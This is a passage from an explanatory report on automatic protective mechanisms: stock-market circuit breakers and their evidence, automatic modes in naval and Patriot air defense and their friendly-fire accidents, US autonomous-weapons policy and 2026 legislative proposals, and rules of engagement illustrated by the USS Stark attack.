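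Later changes focused on how trading reopens after a pause. According to an assessment in Markets Media, one amendment to the price-band plan, which made the home exchanges' procedures more alike, should reduce repeated pauses in the same stock or fund. The events of March 2020 fit that expectation. Some exchanges extended a fund's reopening auction when the price would have fallen outside set limits, and their funds were less likely to pause again within half an hour than funds on an exchange that did not.

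### The four halts of March 2020

The redesigned market-wide breaker triggered for the first time during the panic over COVID-19, and then did so four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

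The halt on March 9 came about four minutes late by one measure, because the computer applied the rule correctly to an index value that lagged behind the market. The S&P 500 uses a stock's price from the previous day until the stock first trades in the regular session, and many New York Stock Exchange stocks open slowly because people help to run the opening auction. Connault calculates that up-to-date prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01. A fund that tracks the index was already down 7 percent at about 9:10.

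Because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, an industry task force considered suspending the breaker for the first part of the day. Several members initially doubted that such early halts made sense, but they came to support keeping the rule unchanged because the opening minutes are often the most volatile and bad news could arrive at 9:29. They also preferred a simple rule that traders had learned to a more complicated, untested one.

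The MWCB Working Group compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the other, turbulent days between February 24 and May 1. More than 9,000 securities halted on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January, so buyers and sellers had not disappeared. Second-to-second volatility in quoted prices fell soon after the reopenings, to roughly the level of the other turbulent days. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it.

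The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but found the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive. Three of the halts began so early that there was little prior trading to compare with. Volatility usually falls after the first part of the morning anyway, so it might have fallen just as much without a halt. In some stocks, it rose after trading resumed. This criticism carries weight because it comes from the body that approved the rules, and because the exchanges were judging their own mechanism.

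The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, sponsored another study, *Circuit breakers and market quality*. It used detailed records of trades and quotes for stocks just inside and outside the S&P 500. On average, returns stabilized after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Index membership made no significant difference, which suggests that index funds were not driving the results. But according to a federation press release, dealers were more reluctant to supply quotes after market-wide halts than after halts in single stocks. Investment Executive reports that the study also found wider bid-ask spreads (the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept). The study also found lower trading costs, so its evidence on how easily people could trade is mixed.

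Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. They found higher volatility and wider spreads immediately after markets reopened, but trading volume also rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped to stabilize the market after making conditions worse at first. Their method suits the question better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but a market-wide halt stops every US stock at once, so any comparison group has to come from other days or other markets.

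Halts in individual securities are far more common, so they are easier to study. Guillaumie and colleagues examined halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on European exchanges. After the halts, volatility was significantly lower and spreads were wider. When a stock also traded on a smaller exchange that had not halted it, trading there nearly stopped as investors waited for the main exchange to set a price.

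Wider spreads are the most consistent finding across these studies, while the volatility findings seem to depend on how soon after the reopening volatility is measured. A halt gives people time but makes trading more expensive for a while. With only four cases, all within ten days of one crisis, it is hard to establish whether a halt also calms people.

### The magnet effect

Traders know the thresholds and can act on them. If the index is down 6 percent and trading will stop at 7, people who need to sell today may sell immediately for fear of being shut out. If enough of them did, their selling would trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Traders may also do the opposite and hold back orders that could trigger a halt, because they don't want to be stuck in one.

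Theory does not settle the matter. Kodres reports that models of prices close to a threshold tend to produce a magnet effect, while models in which traders have different information are more favorable to circuit breakers. Older tests, mostly on futures prices, gave mixed results, and a more recent simulation suggested that the magnet effect would usually dominate.

On January 1, 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day, and again on January 7, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the breaker the next day. Prices were already under strain, so the breaker may not have caused the falls. But after the first pause, shareholders knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would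 end trading for the day, which gave them a strong reason to sell at once. The New York thresholds of October 1997 had been almost as close together, and the second had also closed the market.

Partly because of China's experience, a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended in 2016 that the first US threshold return to 10 percent. The MWCB Working Group rejected this after March 2020. The index had fallen 6.07 percent on March 11 without reaching 7, and 12.18 percent on March 16 without reaching 13. On all four halt days it fell further after the halt, which suggested to the group that prices were not especially drawn to 7 percent. The two near misses are reasonable evidence against a strong magnet effect. The later falls are weaker evidence, because the magnet effect is a rush to trade before a halt, and prices can keep falling afterwards for other reasons. The World Federation's study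 looked more directly at trading before the halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them.

Kodres interprets the same days differently, arguing that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold, which suggests a magnet effect. But Connault's data offer another explanation for March 9, that much of the index's fall after 9:30 came from replacing the previous closing prices of slow-opening stocks with current ones. That part of the fall would have appeared even if nobody had been rushing to sell. On March 16, the halt came within two seconds of the opening, too soon for traders to watch the threshold approach. Only the March 18 halt followed hours of normal trading.

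Exchanges could remove the magnet effect by keeping the thresholds secret. However, Guillaumie and colleagues note that uncertainty about halts may make dealers less willing to trade, and they find no clear evidence on which policy is better. Spacing the thresholds further apart reduces the effect without secrecy. Under the current US rules, the market has to fall another 13 percentage points after the first halt before it closes for the day, compared with 2 in China.

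### South Korea's busy year

The US circuit breaker has not triggered since March 2020. 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026), a Japanese news report, records a 4.36 percent fall in the S&P 500 on November 5, 2026, the largest since April 4, 2025. Neither fall triggered a halt, although the one in April 2025 was nearly 6 percent, enough to require the exchanges to review the circuit breaker.

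South Korea has halted trading far more often. Its circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8 percent down for a minute, and again at 15 percent. A ten-minute auction follows each halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). By July 29, 2026, when investors sold chip stocks over doubts about spending on AI, the breaker had triggered at least eight times that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). In mid-July, Financial News (2026) calculated that more than half of all KOSPI halts on record had occurred in the previous seven months.

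A halt evidently does not determine where prices go next. On June 23 the index was down about 8 percent when trading stopped and closed down 9.99 percent, as Bloomingbit's *Kospi triggers fourth circuit breaker of the year* reports. Three days later it recovered part of its loss after the halt, according to Edaily. Guillaumie and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, expect halts to work best against swings caused by panic or a temporary shortage of cash. When prices are adjusting to real news, a halt mainly delays the adjustment.

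South Korea also has lighter responses that trigger earlier. If futures on the index's largest stocks are down 5 percent for a minute, the exchange suspends computer-driven sell orders for five minutes. This happened on November 5, 2026, when the KOSPI itself was down 4.67 percent, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Pauses in single KOSPI stocks reached a record 29,357 in the first half of the year, according to IANS's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). Percentage thresholds don't become outdated when prices rise, as the old Dow point thresholds did, but when markets become more volatile, they can trigger so often that an emergency measure becomes routine without anyone having chosen that.

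### Why attackers are a harder problem

Markets suit automatic responses for several reasons. A needless halt does far less harm than a needless missile launch, so by the error-cost formula exchanges can act on weak evidence of panic. The trigger is a published number that anyone can check, and everyone knows which bodies wrote and approved the rule. The halt also returns control to people. Connault observes that computers do not need 15 minutes to run an auction, so the long pause is for humans. Even if the pause changes nobody's mind, it gives clearing houses, which guarantee trades, time to check their members' finances and collect money from those with losses. Isolating a computer on a network can similarly give people time to investigate, unlike firing at an aircraft, which cannot be undone.

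Exchanges can also choose a trigger that is hard to manipulate. The MWCB Working Group's industry members opposed using a single traded product as the trigger, partly because a burst of orders in December 2020 had moved the largest S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378 and most of the way back in under a second. Manipulating the S&P 500 index is much harder because it requires moving the prices of many companies together. A defender of a network or a ship has less choice, because the trigger has to respond to traffic or radar signals that the attacker helps produce.

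Most people who sell in a panic want to protect their savings, and they benefit if the market stays orderly. An exchange can make all of them stop at once, but a defender can pause only its own systems, which may be what the attacker wants. For example, taking a hospital's network offline may stop an intruder from spreading, but it also stops staff from reading patients' records.

The US circuit breaker triggered on only five days between 1988 and 2020, and its designers had years to correct the thresholds after the failures of 1997 and 2010. In the meantime, nobody was deliberately searching for the next weakness, as an attacker would.

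## Automatic modes in naval and air defense

Anti-ship missiles can fly low enough that the Earth's curvature hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. Navies responded with weapons that can fire without waiting for a person, and armies did the same against ballistic missiles. These weapons have stopped real attacks but have also killed people on the side using them.

### From the horizon to the ship

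A radar antenna at height *h*₁ can detect an object at height *h*₂, both in meters, out to a distance in kilometers of about

4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

The 4.12 accounts for the size of the Earth and the way the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward. An antenna 15 meters above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 meters from about 25 kilometers away. The missile arrives 84 seconds later if it travels at 300 meters a second, a little below the speed of sound, and 28 seconds later if it travels at 900.

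The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, the ship's interceptor missiles average 900 meters a second, and they must hit the target at least 2 kilometers away to keep debris off the ship. A careful captain also wants time for a second shot after waiting about 3 seconds to see whether the first missed.

| Missile speed | Time from horizon to ship | Time to decide, one shot | Time to decide, with a second shot in reserve |
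|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 84 s | 70 s | 63 s |
| 900 m/s | 28 s | 18 s | 8 s |

Against one slow missile, then, a crew has about a minute to think, and the timing inequality gives no reason to leave people out of the decision. The case for an automatic mode depends on harder attacks. If the missile is three times as fast, the time to decide while keeping a second shot in reserve falls from 63 seconds to 8. If ten slow missiles appear together and one officer spends 8 seconds on each, the officer reaches the ninth too late. The crew may also detect a missile well after it crosses the horizon, because a small missile is hard to pick out among radar reflections from waves.

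Navies can gain some warning time by raising the antenna, but the distance to the radar's horizon grows only with the square root of its height. Doubling the height to 30 meters adds less than 7 kilometers, or about 7 seconds against the fast missile. A radar plane at 8,000 meters could in principle detect the same missile from nearly 380 kilometers away, if one is in the air and watching the right stretch of sea.

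### What the crew authorizes

The Phalanx gun is the last layer of a ship's defense, with an effective range of roughly a mile. One radar searches for approaching objects, and another tracks both the target and the gun's bullets so that the computer can measure how far they miss and correct the aim. In automatic mode, the computer checks whether a contact is getting closer, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. It does not check the coded radio replies that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. Because the gun fires based on how a contact moves, the crew must keep friendly aircraft that move like attackers out of range.

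A sailor can order a Phalanx gun to hold fire, but recent models fire 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 for each second the sailor takes to react. Control therefore depends mostly on the earlier decision to switch on the automatic mode. Leaving it off is also dangerous. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987.

Aegis, which the US Navy first sent to sea in 1983, connects a ship's main radar to its long-range missiles and offers much finer control. Its crew writes "doctrine statements", rules that tell the computer how to treat contacts based on characteristics such as speed, altitude, range, bearing and identity. An invented example is "engage any contact that gives no friendly identity signal, flies below 100 meters at more than 250 meters a second, and approaches from the east within 30 kilometers". This rule contains both a trigger and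 several bounds. Under it, the system would not fire at an airliner cruising at 10,000 meters, whatever the airliner's identity signal.

Paul Scharre describes the modes in *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. In manual mode, sailors carry out each step of an engagement. "Semi-Auto" and "Auto SM" leave more of the preparation to the computer, but even in "Auto SM" a person must act before a missile launches. In "Auto-Special", the ship fires at whatever satisfies an active doctrine statement unless somebody intervenes. Published accounts differ on the details. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) also lists a "casualty" mode, in which the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

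Several doctrine statements can apply at once, so a ship can use different modes for different contacts. The crew could allow automatic fire against very fast, low contacts from the open sea but decide for themselves about everything that comes from a coast with civilian airports. The captain approves the statements and their activation but has to sleep, and so normally delegates authority to fire to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defense during a watch. An automatic engagement can therefore rest on two standing authorizations, one given to the officer and one encoded in the computer.

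To stop an engagement, the crew can cancel the order, deactivate the statement or turn a physical key, the fire inhibit switch, which cuts the connection that lets missiles launch. The key works even if the software is wrong about the situation. Missiles already in flight are harder to stop. US air-defense orders distinguish between "cease fire", which lets missiles in the air continue, and "hold fire", which requires the crew to stop them as well if the equipment allows it. Some older naval interceptors home in on radar energy that the ship reflects off the target, so they lose their guidance if the crew turns the beam away. The crew has little time for any of this. In the example of the fast missile, an interceptor launched at the last moment flies for about two seconds.

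### Objects that fit the Phalanx's trigger

The Phalanx's worst accidents involved objects that moved as a threat would be expected to, or that a crew had put in the gun's path. In October 1989, the USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the US East Coast. The gun hit the drone, but the system was not programmed to account for a destroyed target that still looked like an attacker, so it treated the falling wreckage as a continuing threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

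On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired two Silkworm missiles towards a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that gives an incoming missile's radar a false target. According to a Pentagon review of friendly fire in that war, the Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in an automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, two to three miles away, without causing serious injury. Both defenses worked as designed, but they had never been made compatible. A British destroyer shot down one of the missiles, and the other fell into the sea.

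A ban on firing toward friendly ships would have prevented both accidents. But a missile may come from behind a friendly ship, so the ban would leave a gap in the defense in the direction of each one. Ships in a formation also keep changing position, so the gaps would move and the computer would need the ships' current positions to apply the ban.

Human timing played a larger part in the loss of a US Navy A-6 in June 1996. The plane was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri during an exercise west of Hawaii when the destroyer's Phalanx gun shot it down. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the Japanese gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the plane had left the area that the gun could engage. Because the gun could not distinguish the target from the plane towing it, the safety of the exercise depended on the officer, who could, waiting until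 the plane had left that area.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system protects areas on land from aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each radar track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The crew can approve engagements one by one or let the system fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

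On March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense. The British board of inquiry found several causes, none of them sufficient alone. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning the pilots. The battery lacked some of the codes it needed to identify friendly aircraft, and it had a poor picture of the surrounding traffic because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. The classification criteria were also far too broad, because the designers had written them for anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq might have had. According to the board, if the crew had waited a little longer, the plane's track would probably have stopped meeting the criteria.

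Human operators approved this shot. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and they saw little on the screen to make them do otherwise. A day or two later, a US F-16 pilot's warning receiver indicated that a hostile radar had locked on, and the pilot fired a missile at the source, which was another Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to give people more control over when the launchers fired. In Scharre's account, crews kept the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire immediately. On April 2, a battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because neighboring radars were interfering with each other. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare and not realizing that this order was now the decision to fire. The system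 was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and its missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged in a 2005 report that all nine of Patriot's engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles had succeeded or probably succeeded. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. That ratio creates a severe base-rate problem, because even a very low error rate can produce several false engagements for every ten or so real ones. Patriot made two, or about one for every 20,000 friendly flights. The error rate per observation was lower still, since many batteries tracked the same flights and had millions of opportunities to misclassify them.

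The board found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected, in which hesitation would be fatal and few friendly aircraft would be nearby. In Iraq, however, crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that battery crews knew too little about the battle around them. It recommended involving operators more and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

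John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, studied the crews after the accidents. The general who asked for his help described their job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley concluded that the Army had automated the system without redesigning the crews' remaining job, then trained them in routine drills that gave them little basis for doubting the computer. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. His proposed remedy is expensive because a supervisor who can recognize a rare error needs more expertise than an operator who carries out each step.

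### The supervisor's task

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts generalize this criticism in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), drawing on a sample of 28 air defense systems and several notorious accidents. They argue that decades of automation have left the human operator with a minimal but impossibly complex task. The computer detects, classifies and ranks the targets, and often needs only a person's consent. But to consent well, the operator would have to understand how the system reaches its results and where it tends to fail, know what is happening outside, and question a particular classification, all within seconds.

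The Tornado case supports them on every point. The crew did not know how broad the criteria were, had an incomplete picture of the air traffic and received a classification they had learned to believe. But a study built around accidents can't show how often supervision works, because there is rarely a public inquiry when an operator correctly stops an engagement. Automation also doesn't explain every accident in this field. When the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew made the decision to fire.

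Combat in the Red Sea is a better test because it produced many engagements instead of a few famous failures. From October 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen attacked shipping and warships with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. According to the US Navy, its ships had fired nearly 400 munitions in response by January 2025, including about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors and 160 shells from their main guns. No attack hit a US warship. The Navy also sent recordings of engagements to analysts on land, who returned advice on radar settings and tactics within days instead of the weeks this had once taken. This let crews correct mistakes between attacks, which the Patriot crews of 2003 had little chance to do.

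This record is serious evidence against Bode and Watts's argument, although it does not quite justify automatic fire. Vice Admiral Cooper said in 2024 that crews had nine to fifteen seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile. People still made that decision, with computers preparing the engagement for them. The Navy has said little in public about how often ships used fully automatic modes. The USS Gravely's last-second interception shows that the Phalanx can save a ship when earlier layers of defense fail, but a single case can't establish its error rate.

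Mistakes in the Red Sea also complicate the argument. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a US drone that it could not identify, and both missed for technical reasons. On December 22, 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier for an incoming missile and shot it down. The two aviators ejected, and another of the ship's missiles narrowly missed a second jet. The Navy's investigation criticized the captain's decision, poor training, faulty identification equipment and weak coordination with the carrier. People decided to fire in both incidents, but having a person approve each shot did not make up for the lack of information, which was much the same as the one Bode and Watts describe.

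### The US exemption for urgent defense

US policy is more lenient toward automatic defensive weapons than toward other autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Supervised weapons that defend people against "time-critical or saturation attacks" have been exempt from these approvals since 2012. The Department of Defense's 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive differ in what else they exempt.

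| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | By a human | By an operator |
| Permitted targets | Any except humans | Materiel |
| Sites with people | Defense of the site | Also by networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard | Onboard defense | Onboard or networked defense |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt when operationally deployed |
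| Attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack | Yes | Yes for sites and platforms with people, but no such condition for uncrewed ones |

Weapons exempt from senior review still go through ordinary procurement, testing and legal review, and in 2023 the department added a requirement to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. It also tightened some general rules. The 2012 text limited engagements to a time frame consistent with the commander's intentions, and the 2023 text adds a geographic area. Controls must now indicate clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. This rule addresses the kind of confusion that killed White, when an officer thought the launchers would wait.

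Exempting networked weapons, and not only those on the ship under attack, has a practical basis, because a missile heading for one ship may come within range of another ship's interceptors sooner. But it also weakens a natural limit. A gun that protects its own ship can act only near that ship, where the captain has the best view of the situation and the strongest interest in deciding correctly. In networked defense, the sensor, the weapon and the supervisor may all be in different places, as they partly were in the Patriot accidents.

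The clause on uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify when the harms of error are compared. Losing an uncrewed boat costs money and may end a mission, but losing a crewed ship may kill hundreds of people. Mistakenly shooting down a passing aircraft does the same harm in both cases. The restriction to materiel would not obviously prevent this, since an aircraft with people in it is still materiel. The formula for weighing errors therefore implies that a weapon protecting an uncrewed boat should need stronger evidence before it fires. Yet this is the clause that does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. One counterargument is that nobody on board can take over if the radio link fails, but that is hard to reconcile with an exemption that depends on an operator's supervision.

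In Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change". That description fits the review process, which kept its two stages, better than it fits the exemption. The change was at least deliberate and public, unlike the gradual widening that can occur without anyone deciding on it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cites internal rules on periodically reissuing directives as one reason for the revision, so officials revisited the question partly because of a schedule.

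Even weapons outside the exemption can skip the senior review. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary may waive one or both stages when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 text did not allow a waiver of the legal review. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notifying Congress of such waivers.

Neither version of the directive covers cyberspace capabilities. An AI that defends a computer network therefore falls outside the main US policy on autonomous weapons, including its rules on testing and supervision.

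### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3, 2026 to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. No news report of a new version had appeared by early December. The department may have issued one without publicity, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

The memorandum gives only a general idea of what an update should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, but it also requires systems that respect the chain of command and remain controllable, meaning that their operation and outcomes can be monitored and corrected when necessary. A supervised automatic mode could meet that definition without anyone approving individual shots. The memorandum also instructs agencies to ensure that no company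 can disable an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This partly settles who may revoke an authorization. A supplier that disagrees with how the military is using its defensive AI may not switch the system off during a war, so the power to withdraw permission stays with the chain of command.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum to warn that a hurried rewrite could endanger US and allied forces. He asked how the department would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The Patriot accidents support his warning, because the people most likely to fly near a US air-defense battery are Americans and their allies.

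### Supervision rules in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting some of these requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the 2027 defense authorization bill, finished on June 10, would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Controllers would receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and ban using autonomy or AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

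Phalanx and Aegis could probably satisfy the supervision rules as they stand, since a crew can watch both and stop them. A missile that finds its own target beyond radio contact would be less likely to satisfy them, at least if lawmakers expect someone to be able to intervene after launch. The rules are therefore stricter for independent weapons than for supervised defenses, even though supervised defenses, on ships and on land, caused the accidents described here, and a supervisor's formal power to intervene would not have helped the Tornado's crew.

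The committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses might do more. It would collect cases in which a system misclassified a friendly aircraft but nobody fired, which should be far more common than shootdowns. Engineers could use them to estimate the false-alarm rate and narrow overly broad criteria before anyone dies. Testing is also essential, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds, just as the bill would make it responsible for checking these systems against realistic opponents.

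The bill contains the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) links to a provision by Senator Mark Kelly. The bill also repeats the directive's requirement of appropriate human judgment but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes, does not specify what that judgment would involve. A commander could plausibly meet the standard by approving each shot or by approving a doctrine statement the day before.

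These rules are best treated as a proposal, because there is no confirmation that Congress has enacted the bill or that they survived the negotiations. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the bill in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the two chambers have to agree on one text. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, described the bill as almost done in an analysis that was online by September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary still online in mid-November, refers to it by its Senate number, S. 4784.

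### A minimum of five seconds

A more specific proposal would give the operator at least five seconds to decide before a system uses force, except in certain defensive uses. This rule is attractive because an inspector can check a log to see whether five seconds passed, whereas people can disagree about what counts as "appropriate" judgment.

By the earlier calculation, an operator has about a minute to respond to one slow missile and 18 seconds to respond to one fast missile with a single shot, so there would be time for a five-second window. Keeping a second shot in reserve against the fast missile leaves only 8 seconds, and the window would use most of them. The window would be impossible for the Phalanx, because a missile at 900 meters a second crosses the last 1.5 kilometers in less than two seconds. The rule would need an exemption to avoid disabling this last layer of defense, but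 it would then not apply to the Phalanx or to ships under saturation attack, where automatic fire is most likely.

Much would depend on who decides that a use is defensive. An exemption for any weapon that protects friendly forces could cover most of a battlefield. A narrower test would be whether five seconds were available when the system detected the attack, which could be checked afterwards against the ship's recorded radar data. Even with a minimum window, a crew could make the wrong decision, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did with about a minute available.

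## Rules of engagement: authorizing human judgment in advance

Armed forces also authorize people in advance to use force. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and how forces may fight. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US handbook for military lawyers, notes that commanders in the field may be unable to reach their superiors. The superiors therefore decide beforehand what would justify force, and the person on the spot judges whether it has happened.

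### How the US standing rules work

US forces abroad follow standing rules of engagement that date from June 2005. The full document is secret, but the U.S. Department of Defense (2023) has released a redacted version. The rules stay in force until someone rescinds them. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) cites a report that revisions were scheduled, but the 2005 version was still current in 2020.

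Under these rules, a unit commander has a right and a duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that US authorities have designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against them. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, meant to obstruct a US mission. Commanders at any level may judge whether force is imminent, a term that "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

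Necessity and proportionality limit the response. If an armed speedboat fires on a destroyer, the destroyer may fire back only while the boat keeps attacking or threatening to. It may use a heavier gun than the boat's if it needs one to stop the attack, but it may not go on to shell the boat's home port. If there is time, the crew should first warn the boat and give it a chance to withdraw.

A boat that races towards the destroyer without firing is a harder case. The released text includes examples of hostile intent but also a warning that no list of actions will define it in every case. Commanders must weigh all the facts they know. In Kaplow's terms, hostile intent is therefore a standard, whereas the criteria a Phalanx gun applies are a rule. The standard can cover attacks that nobody foresaw, such as a fishing boat full of explosives, but two commanders may look at the same boat and reach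 opposite conclusions.

A superior can remove most of this judgment by declaring a force hostile. Troops must still identify its members correctly, but may then fire on them without waiting for a hostile act or intent, unless those members are surrendering or too sick or badly wounded to fight.

The rules leave some powers with the commander on the spot and reserve others.

| Power | Who holds it | What a superior may do |
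|---|---|---|
| Defending one's own unit | The unit commander | Nothing may remove it |
| Defending oneself | Each service member | The unit commander may limit it |
| Defending foreign forces or civilians | The president or defense secretary | They must grant it first |
| Using specially restricted weapons or tactics | The president, defense secretary or a regional commander | They must grant it first |
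| Using other lawful weapons or tactics | The commander on the spot | Superiors may restrict it |

The last two rows depend on "supplemental measures", which adapt the rules to a mission. Some grant a power that senior leaders had reserved, and others restrict what commanders could otherwise do. A commander who makes the approved rules stricter must notify the defense secretary.

### USS Stark: authority that nobody used

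In May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf, where Iraqi aircraft often attacked merchant ships. Staff officers had told the Stark's leaders that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form, reconstructed what followed.

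At 8:58 p.m. on May 17, the Stark's radar detected an Iraqi Mirage jet. At 9:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asked permission to send a standard radio warning. The tactical action officer replied, "No, wait". The jet turned towards the ship two minutes later, but nobody in the control room noticed until about 9:07, when the jet launched the first of two missiles. The Stark first radioed the pilot at 9:08, and the first missile hit a minute later. The ship never fired a weapon, and 37 sailors died.

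The rules had allowed the crew to do much more. The regional orders included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp's inquiry found that the rules allowed the Stark to warn the aircraft and defend itself before the first hit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When it was 39 miles away, the Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys.

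The Stark's officers had some reason to expect no attack, since Iraq had flown about 330 such missions in nine months without attacking a US warship. But by the error-cost formula, a low probability of attack is a reason to avoid only the responses with serious downsides. Hailing the pilot and arming the decoys had almost none, so the crew's clearest mistake was to delay these steps, which were well short of shooting.

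One explanation, from the U.S. Naval Institute article, is that having "authority" to act is not the same as being expected to act. Senior officers worried about mines and political incidents, such as shooting down a near-ally's plane, and their briefings may have encouraged general restraint. The Navy nevertheless reprimanded the captain and the tactical action officer, and both left the service (Los Angeles Times, *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*). The admiral who punished them acknowledged that the attack was unexpected and came from a source the Navy had not considered likely to be hostile.

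### USS Vincennes: accurate data, mistaken crew

After the attack, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules that clarified their authority to act on hostile intent and stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The change appears in papers attached to a later official inquiry, Fogarty's (1988) *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*.

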